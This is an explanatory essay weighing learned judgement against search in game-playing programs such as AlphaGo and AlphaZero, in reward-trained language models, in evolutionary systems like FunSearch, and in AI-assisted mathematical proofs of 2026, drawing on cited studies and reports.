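In the first part, *z* is the actual result of the game, so the network learns to predict who wins. In the second, *π* is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, so the network learns to assign higher probabilities to the moves the search visited more often. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another, while the policy gave each move a probability of 50%. The second part of the penalty is then 0.69. If the policy changes its probabilities to 80% and 20%, this part falls to 0.50, the lowest possible value for that position.

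Silver and colleagues measured how much of the search ended up in the network using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search. Its network alone scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Learned judgement alone was therefore nearly as strong as judgement and search together had been two years before. But the network alone was still 2,130 points behind the same network with search, and would almost never beat it.

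AlphaGo Zero is also evidence that machine intuition isn't only borrowed from people. The team trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations they had not known. It mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, whereas people learn about them early, as beginners.

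### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, separately, using almost the same method for each. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program that scored positions using hand-written rules, after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues then had the two programs play 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so.

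This is the best-known evidence that learned judgement can replace search, but it is easy to overstate. Although AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, it didn't necessarily do less computation, because a neural network takes far longer to evaluate a position than a hand-written formula does. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips, and its training used about 5,000 more to generate practice games. Its intuition made it much more selective than Stockfish, but it was still much less selective than a grandmaster. At Kasparov's two positions a second, a person would examine 120 positions in a minute, and AlphaZero examined 40,000 times as many.

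Stockfish's developers responded by giving it learned judgement too, in the form of a small neural network that runs fast enough for a very large search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the May 2025 version of Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine. The best player therefore combined a relatively crude intuition with an enormous search.

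### Strong chess without search

Researchers have since tested how well a program can play by intuition alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave them about 15 billion examples, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

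The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

But the network's rating was only 2,299 against other programs on the same website. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People and programs mostly play in separate groups, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit from the network's later mistakes. And a chess master who studied the games thought the network made occasional tactical errors, which programs exploit more reliably.

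Because the network did not plan ahead, it could fail to finish a game it was winning. When many moves were winning, it rated them all nearly the same and could keep switching between plans. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The program that reached 2,895 therefore had some help from search, but only in positions it was already winning.

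In a separate tournament, the team compared programs with and without search, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. For these two, the figures without search come from either the policy or the value, whichever played better alone.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
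| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2,711 |

The programs differ in their training and in the information they receive about earlier moves, so small differences between rows mean little. Comparisons within a row are more informative. Searching just 400 simulations per move added about 480 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. Leela's intuition alone came close to AlphaZero with search, but search still helped Leela nearly as much as it helped AlphaZero.

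Leela's developers later switched to a transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows positions in which the transformer makes good long-term judgements without search. In one, it correctly evaluates the position as a draw and finds the only move that saves the game. The move leads to a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, investigated how a Leela network chooses a move. They broke its internal activity into simpler features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate". They then switched features off one at a time and measured how the move probabilities changed. They found that the network processes several candidate moves in parallel, taking account of which squares a bishop controls or a rook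 defends. This looks more like many small tactical considerations at once than a single flash of recognition. Playing "without search" means only that no program outside the network tries out moves, so the network may still do some looking ahead internally.

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where the network chose the wrong move. White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network placing too much weight on a defensive role of one of White's pawns. The network's intuition is at grandmaster level, but it missed a checkmate that even the shallowest search, or a patient beginner, would have found.

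### The exchange rate between training and search

If training turns search into judgement, training should be able to replace search at some rate, which *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against each other. An existing program can play perfectly on boards this small, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

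On the 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation in search. A player that needed to examine 300 positions per move would then need only about 20. This reduction stops when the player examines a single position per move, because no search is left to remove.

Training a program's intuition takes compute once, whereas search takes compute on every move. Suppose that training uses as much compute as searching for a million moves. Ten times as much training then adds the compute of nine million moves and saves 14/15 of the compute for each later move, so it reduces the total after about 9.6 million moves. Jones was surprised that extra training could replace so much search, since training has to prepare a player for every position and search deals with only one.

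Jones found no sudden jumps in strength that might indicate a key insight. A player with twice as much computation won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. A player drawing 200 numbers would beat one drawing 100 two times out of three. Hex players may work in a similar way, each having a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, with the better strategy winning. Learned intuition would then closely resemble search carried out in advance. Jones warned that the match might be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew considerably more slowly with training computation in the board games Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. The exchange rate for Hex shouldn't be applied to mathematics or science without new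 measurements.

### Was move 37 creative?

On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Playing there at that stage went strongly against Go tradition, and professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place to help AlphaGo win. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human player choosing the move at about one in 10,000.

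The selection rule helps to explain how AlphaGo could play the move anyway. With equal numbers of visits, a move with a *P* of 0.0001 gets a bonus 4,000 times smaller than a move with a *P* of 0.40. The policy can't have been the reason the search chose such a move. The search must have kept returning to it because the value network and the quick simulated games gave good results for positions further down the tree. AlphaGo therefore found the move by combining search with a learned judgement of positions, even though its policy rated the move as one a person would be very unlikely to play.

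In *8 years later* (2024), Lee argues that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo has to be creative and not just good at calculating. The size of the game doesn't prove this, because a game with more positions might only require better calculation. His expert opinion of the moves is stronger evidence.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) also call move 37 an authentic creative discovery, because it originated in AlphaGo and not in a human game. They classify it as what Boden calls exploratory creativity, since AlphaGo found something new within the rules of Go but couldn't have changed those rules. They also discuss creativity researcher Mark Runco's stricter view that a creator must have its own motives and find its own problems, as well as make a creative product. By that standard AlphaGo was not creative, since people gave it both the game and the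 goal. Runco calls the output of such systems "pseudo-creativity".

Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, takes a position between these. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he calls the move a creative spark but writes that true invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

The disagreement is mostly about how strictly to define "creative". If it means finding something new, surprising and valuable, move 37 qualifies, and it counts against the claim that machines only search while people supply the decisive ideas. But the move isn't evidence that machines can form new concepts or choose worthwhile goals. Lee also played a surprising move in the fourth game, which he won. His move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones, and IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that AlphaGo then seemed to falter.

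People have also learned from the machines. Budd and Scarfe report that Go players became more accurate and more creative after AlphaGo, especially once open-source programs let them study the analysis as well as the moves. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, compared them to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past" (Google DeepMind, 2018).

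### What games supply that most of life lacks

Expert iteration depends on three things built into board games. Fixed rules specify every legal move. The rules also determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, so the program can simulate play perfectly. Finally, every game ends with a clear result, which shows whether the program's judgement was right.

These conditions allow far more practice than a person could ever get. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A doctor can't treat the same patient in 1,600 different ways and compare the results, and a scientist may wait decades to learn whether a theory was worth pursuing. Some later programs learn their own simulator from experience, but errors in that simulator can lead the search to poor choices.

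The learned intuition is also narrow. Budd and Scarfe write that AlphaZero would fail at chess with one changed rule unless it trained again from scratch, whereas the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could adapt at once. They add that such programs can misjudge strange positions even in the game they trained on. Retraining is quick in chess, where AlphaZero needed only hours to surpass the best existing program, and researchers have used it to explore new versions of the rules faster than people could. Retraining is much harder where practice is slow or mistakes have serious consequences.

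Formal mathematics is one of the few serious fields that resemble a game. The rules of logic are fixed, a proof-checking program can work out the result of each step, and a finished proof is a clear win. DeepMind's AlphaProof took advantage of this by combining a language model with AlphaZero's methods of learning and search. Together with a geometry program, it performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. But the competition supplied the problems, and the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving.

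## Do language models solve hard problems by judgement or by trying many answers?

A language model can search in two ways, although it has no game board or tree of moves. It can write down an idea, test it and try another within a single answer. Software can also run the model on the same question many times and keep the answers that pass a checker. Both kinds of search need judgement, because the model has to come up with each idea before anything can test it.

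### Searching within one answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution of possible answers a model has learned from the single answer a user sees. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model can use its own text as scratch paper.

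In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how reward training (reinforcement learning with a checker) changes what a model writes. They used a small model and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Answers became twice as long, and the word "Wait" appeared about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. In one successful answer, the model reached a total of 809, then wrote "Wait" and checked for double-counting.

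Writing "Wait" doesn't help by itself. When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write it at fixed kinds of places, the model's success rate fell to 4.5%. Pausing is useful only where the reasoning may have gone wrong, so even this simple search depends on judging when to check.

### Answering with little or no working

Without written steps, a model has to rely on something much closer to intuition, because it makes one pass through its layers for each token and cannot write down alternatives. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues showed that one pass can involve a lot of judgement, but it had learned only chess.

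Language models do much better on mathematics and physics problems when they have room to write more. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they started from, and selected problems on which the trained models did better under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%, so they were able to solve most of the problems but often needed more tokens to do it.

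Some of the extra writing was probably hesitation. In a separate training run, Yang found that reward training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" without reducing accuracy on problems the model finished both before and after training. Zhang and colleagues saw such words increase because their starting model rarely used them, whereas Yang's already wrote long chains of reasoning.

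Another way to test judgement is to ask for a choice before the results are known. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave 14 models a task in progress and two possible directions, and asked which was better. The models averaged 62.3% when the text so far contained a decisive fact. When only further work could show which direction was right, they averaged 21.0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing under the study's scoring. These models were poor at predicting which direction would prove better, which is where a search most needs guidance.

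### What many attempts can buy

Suppose that one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*. All of *k* independent attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 0.001, then 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have a more than 99% chance. A model with poor judgement can therefore match one with good judgement by making many more attempts.

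The price of poor judgement rises steeply with the length of the solution. Imagine a solution made of 50 decisions, each with ten options and only one right choice, and a model that can't recover from a mistake:

| Chance of choosing right at each decision | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (pure guessing) | 10<sup>−50</sup> | about 7 × 10<sup>49</sup> |
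| 80% | 0.0014% | about 49,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 135 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 |

Raising the accuracy of each decision from 80% to 90% cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 360. If a model with 90% accuracy also caught half its mistakes as it went along, its accuracy would rise to 95% and it would need 9 attempts instead of 135. Pure guessing doesn't solve long problems, so a language model that solves one after a thousand attempts has still relied mostly on judgement.

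Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software. An early open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct fix for 56%, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed with a single attempt.

But if every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Nearly half remained, so the model's chance of fixing many of these must have been very close to zero. Repetition can't help where that chance is zero, and it helps very little where the model makes the same mistake every time.

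Trying many answers also works only when each attempt is cheap. OpenAI could set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but nobody can run 10,000 clinical trials to find one good drug.

Finally, trying many answers only works if something can recognise the right one. Suppose *p* is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are then right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. A proof-checking program is far more reliable, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If someone has translated the original problem wrongly, the program can accept a valid proof that doesn't solve that problem.

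### Does reward training teach new abilities?

Reward training raises *p*. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. If it doesn't, a model's ideas are limited to what it learned from text that people or other models wrote, which would support the search view.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the debate. It compared models before and after reward training, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small. When *k* reached the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128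 attempts per problem.

In another experiment, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already write, but had made some other solutions harder to find. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve.

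Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. So Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. In one school-level set, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems that the starting model had solved. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still objects to counting answers alone. It proposes a measure that also requires correct reasoning and argues that reward training promotes such reasoning.

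#### Why training stops at the edge of what a model can do

The training method itself suggests why new abilities might be rare. In the usual version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and every attempt gets a number:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the spread of rewards in the group

Suppose that two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. When *p* is 0.0001, all eight are wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

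Go programs don't have this difficulty. In expert iteration, one side wins every practice game, however badly the program plays, whereas a language model can fail every attempt at a hard problem and have no correct answer to learn from.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small amount of outside help to increase the share of problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. They identified problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reward training, repeating the cycle three times. The share of problems solved rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

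#### Is the overtaking real?

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined the evidence that starting models overtake their trained versions when given many attempts. Starting models write longer answers and run out of tokens more often, which distorts the comparison. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. Of nine trained models tested at ordinary token limits, only one showed a statistically convincing early lead and later loss, and it failed a stricter test. With a generous token limit and 1,060 new problems, two small trained models fell behind their starting model somewhere between 10 and 65 attempts, but two larger ones didn't.

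Yang also found where the losses came from. Before training, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average training helped with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. Training had in effect given it a strong but mistaken intuition, which usually persisted even when the model was shown the beginning of a correct solution.

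*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that reconciles some of the conflicting results. If training reduces the success rate on the hardest problems, the starting model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts, under an assumption about how finely the hard problems vary in difficulty. If training doesn't reduce that rate, the starting model never overtakes the trained one.

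#### Building new procedures from old ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to observe a model learning something new. They first taught it to apply invented operations to strings of letters, one operation at a time. Reward training then taught it to apply two in a row, in combinations it had not seen, and it could then handle longer chains too.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial language in which they could check every step. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". They trained a small network on single steps, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the starting network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while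 the trained network solved such problems within 16. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a".

The team got a similar result with a real language model and logic circuits. The model applied one shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although nobody had shown it the shortcut and training had never required it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare these merged steps to the chunks that Chase and Simon described in chess masters.

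This is good evidence that reward training can build new procedures. It is less clear how much the training expands the range of problems a model can solve, because the token limit made the shortcuts necessary. With a higher limit, the starting network might have solved some of the same problems by the longer method.

Other results are negative. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training extended a model's ability to chain calculations only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. A model that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual mathematical skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

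#### The results of late 2026

The newest studies mostly support Yue and colleagues on the size of the effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a model got right only after reward training, and found that the model before that training could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. It also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

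Shan Yang split the gains of the 20 trained models into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. At first, 144 physics problems seemed solvable only by a trained model, but after repeated sampling or a close reading, only about five of them (3.5%) still did.

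Zhang and colleagues measured how much training has to change a model's behaviour to produce its gains. They let the starting model write the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Most of the benefit came later in the answers, from thousands of small choices about wording, numbers and when to check. With the substitutions, the starting model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

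So reward training, at least in small models, mainly improves judgement about which of the available next steps to take. This supports the search view less than it seems to, because "already available" is a weak standard. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, and AlphaGo Zero's first random games could in principle have included brilliant ones. AlphaGo Zero acquired intuition by making good moves likely, and reward training does the same for good steps in an argument. But AlphaGo Zero improved far beyond its starting point, while these models seldom got much beyond what they could already do given many attempts. The models that Shan Yang compared had at most 32 billion weights, though, so the results may not carry over to much larger models with longer training.

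### Search guided by a score

Independent attempts waste whatever the failures got partly right. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, keep the partial successes and build on them. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe FunSearch as a loop that evolves computer programs:

1. People choose a problem and write an evaluator, a program that gives every candidate a score.
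2. FunSearch takes some earlier programs from a large and varied pool and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes a new program intended to do better.
4. A computer runs the new program, and the evaluator scores what it produces. Good programs join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The task is to find the largest such set among the 6,561 points with eight coordinates, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around from 2 back to 0. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The result is easy to check because each of the set's 130,816 pairs of points has exactly one third point on the same line, and a computer only has to confirm that this third point is not in the set.

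Scoring partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a discovery takes ten improvements, and one suggestion in 100 achieves the next one. A model that had to get all ten right in a single attempt would need about 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If the evaluator detects each improvement as it comes, about 1,000 suggestions are enough. This works only if each intermediate step scores better than the one before. If a problem gives no credit until the last step, the loop does no better than independent attempts.

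The model's judgement is used in step 3, where it has to suggest changes that make sense as code and have a reasonable chance of helping. Random edits would almost never do this. The model doesn't have to pick the best suggestion, because the evaluator does that, or decide which problem is worth solving, because people have already done so.

AlphaEvolve uses a stronger language model, rewrites whole files instead of single functions, and can optimize for several scores at once. Among other results, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Ju and Dong consider both systems highly effective at finding particular objects, but note that the systems depend on an evaluator and don't attempt to formulate the concepts that connect different parts of mathematics.

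By mid-2026, a general-purpose model could run much of such a loop by itself. *Brute intelligence*, a blog post by benn, describes how the mathematician Dmitry Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove a conjecture. Rybin gave the model the problem, with the instruction "You should do a breakthrough" in the first message. Three more messages told it to keep going until it had a complete counterexample, and none of them suggested a mathematical idea. Benn calls this "brute intelligence", meaning that a machine makes educated guesses, tests them, learns from the results and tries again.

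## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show?

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

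The results of those six months are the largest body of evidence on whether machines can contribute more than search. The answer depends on how the system found each proof, how many attempts it needed, and who had the key idea. Correctness alone is not enough, because a long enough search could in principle find any proof.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a short social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model with work that led to the answer.

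The conjecture is about functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a function is locally invertible if, near any given input, different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that every such locally invertible function also gives different outputs for any two different inputs, however far apart. Local invertibility doesn't guarantee this for functions in general. For example, when a car park's spiral ramp is seen from above, any small movement along it changes a car's position, yet two cars on different floors can be in the same position.

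The counterexample turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into three others:

- *u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Mathematicians test for local invertibility with the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches small volumes. Here it equals −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the function is locally invertible. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), as readers can check by hand.

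The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a function. For a function of this degree, the determinant can have up to 1,330 terms, and all of them except the constant must cancel. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them, so a solution looks like a miracle. (Tao's post compares 1,299 equations with 120 coefficients, but the first figure is an arithmetical slip and the second counts one polynomial instead of three.)

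The number of candidates supports the same conclusion. The counterexample's coefficients are all whole numbers between −3 and 12. A program that tried every function of this degree with whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12 would have about 10<sup>503</sup> to test. Even if it tried only functions with exactly 16 nonzero coefficients, about 3 × 10<sup>49</sup> would remain.

#### The idea behind the counterexample

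Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the function behaves as it does, and Tao's version of the explanation starts from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* gives a cubic. The cubic alone doesn't determine *L*, because a typical cubic has three linear factors. For example, (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) could have come from *L* = *t* − 1, *t* − 2 or *t* − 3, so three different inputs give the same output.

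Now suppose someone knows *L* was close to *t* − 1. If the cubic changes slightly, they can still find *L* by picking the factor whose root is nearest to 1. Like the car park ramp, multiplication is therefore locally invertible, even though different inputs can give the same output.

The rest of the work is to get the numbers of inputs and outputs right. In two variables, *L* and *Q* have five coefficients between them and their product has four, whereas the counterexample needs three inputs and three outputs. Tao imposes two conditions:

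- A certain combination of the coefficients of *L* and *Q* must equal 1. This stops anyone from doubling *L* and halving *Q*, which would leave the product unchanged, and it also prevents *L* and *Q* from having a factor in common.
- One coefficient of the cubic must equal 1.

The pairs that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional space. The counterexample works only if polynomials can flatten this space into ordinary three-dimensional space. They can, though there was no obvious reason to expect it, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

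In these terms, the three inputs listed earlier are three ways of splitting one cubic, *s*²*t* − *t*³/4:

| Input | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | *s*² − *t*²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *st* + *t*²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − *t*/2 | −*st* + *t*²/2 |

This explanation came later, so it doesn't show that Fable had the idea of multiplying polynomials. The model may have found the formula another way and searched a good deal before finding it. A person also suggested the question. But Fable must have had some way to avoid almost all of the 10<sup>49</sup> wrong candidates, and according to the search view, people do the work of knowing where to look.

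### Navier–Stokes and the 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The question of whether smooth flow can break down is roughly 90 years old, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

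This was search on an enormous scale. Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026) reports that the run used 130 billion tokens and that its agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. That is about 270 messages per agent, so the 10,000 agents were not working independently.

Who had the key idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of using their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model.

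If Buckmaster is right, the agents searched along a route others had chosen, which fits the search view well. Even then, it isn't clear how much of the route came from people, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI. If OpenAI is right, its agents chose the route themselves. The result is therefore weaker evidence for either view than its fame suggests. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, blow-up without any outside force.

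### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, spread across most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review for the website Paradigm 3, reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. By the time of the review, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

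These results took far less searching than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. On those figures, the Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as an average October result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

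The cost was already low in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that solving all ten problems that month took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

OpenAI went beyond its standard procedure for one of the October results, and probably used much more computing. The result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip. The model proved there are none beyond 7/8 and so, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

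This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can be from its predicted value. The error is now at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, compared with roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup> if the zeros are all on the centre line. For primes below 10<sup>16</sup>, these limits are about 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup>.

It is harder to say how the model arrived at its ideas. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the others, outsiders have to judge from the finished proof and the amount of computing used.

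### Does a 9% success rate mean brute force?

OpenAI's model failed on about 91% of the 4,000 problems, and Emerald Book infers from this that the model was a brute-force guessing machine. The article argues that a system capable of reasoning would recognise a dead end instead of guessing thousands of times. It describes agents that try permutations of formal code until a proof checker accepts one.

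This confuses the share of problems solved with the number of attempts per problem. A system that solves 9% of problems fails on 91% whether it makes one attempt at each or a billion, but only the billion attempts would be brute force. Emerald Book also says that OpenAI used the same swarm of agents as for Navier–Stokes, which doesn't fit the single agents that Dent reports or the three hours of computing.

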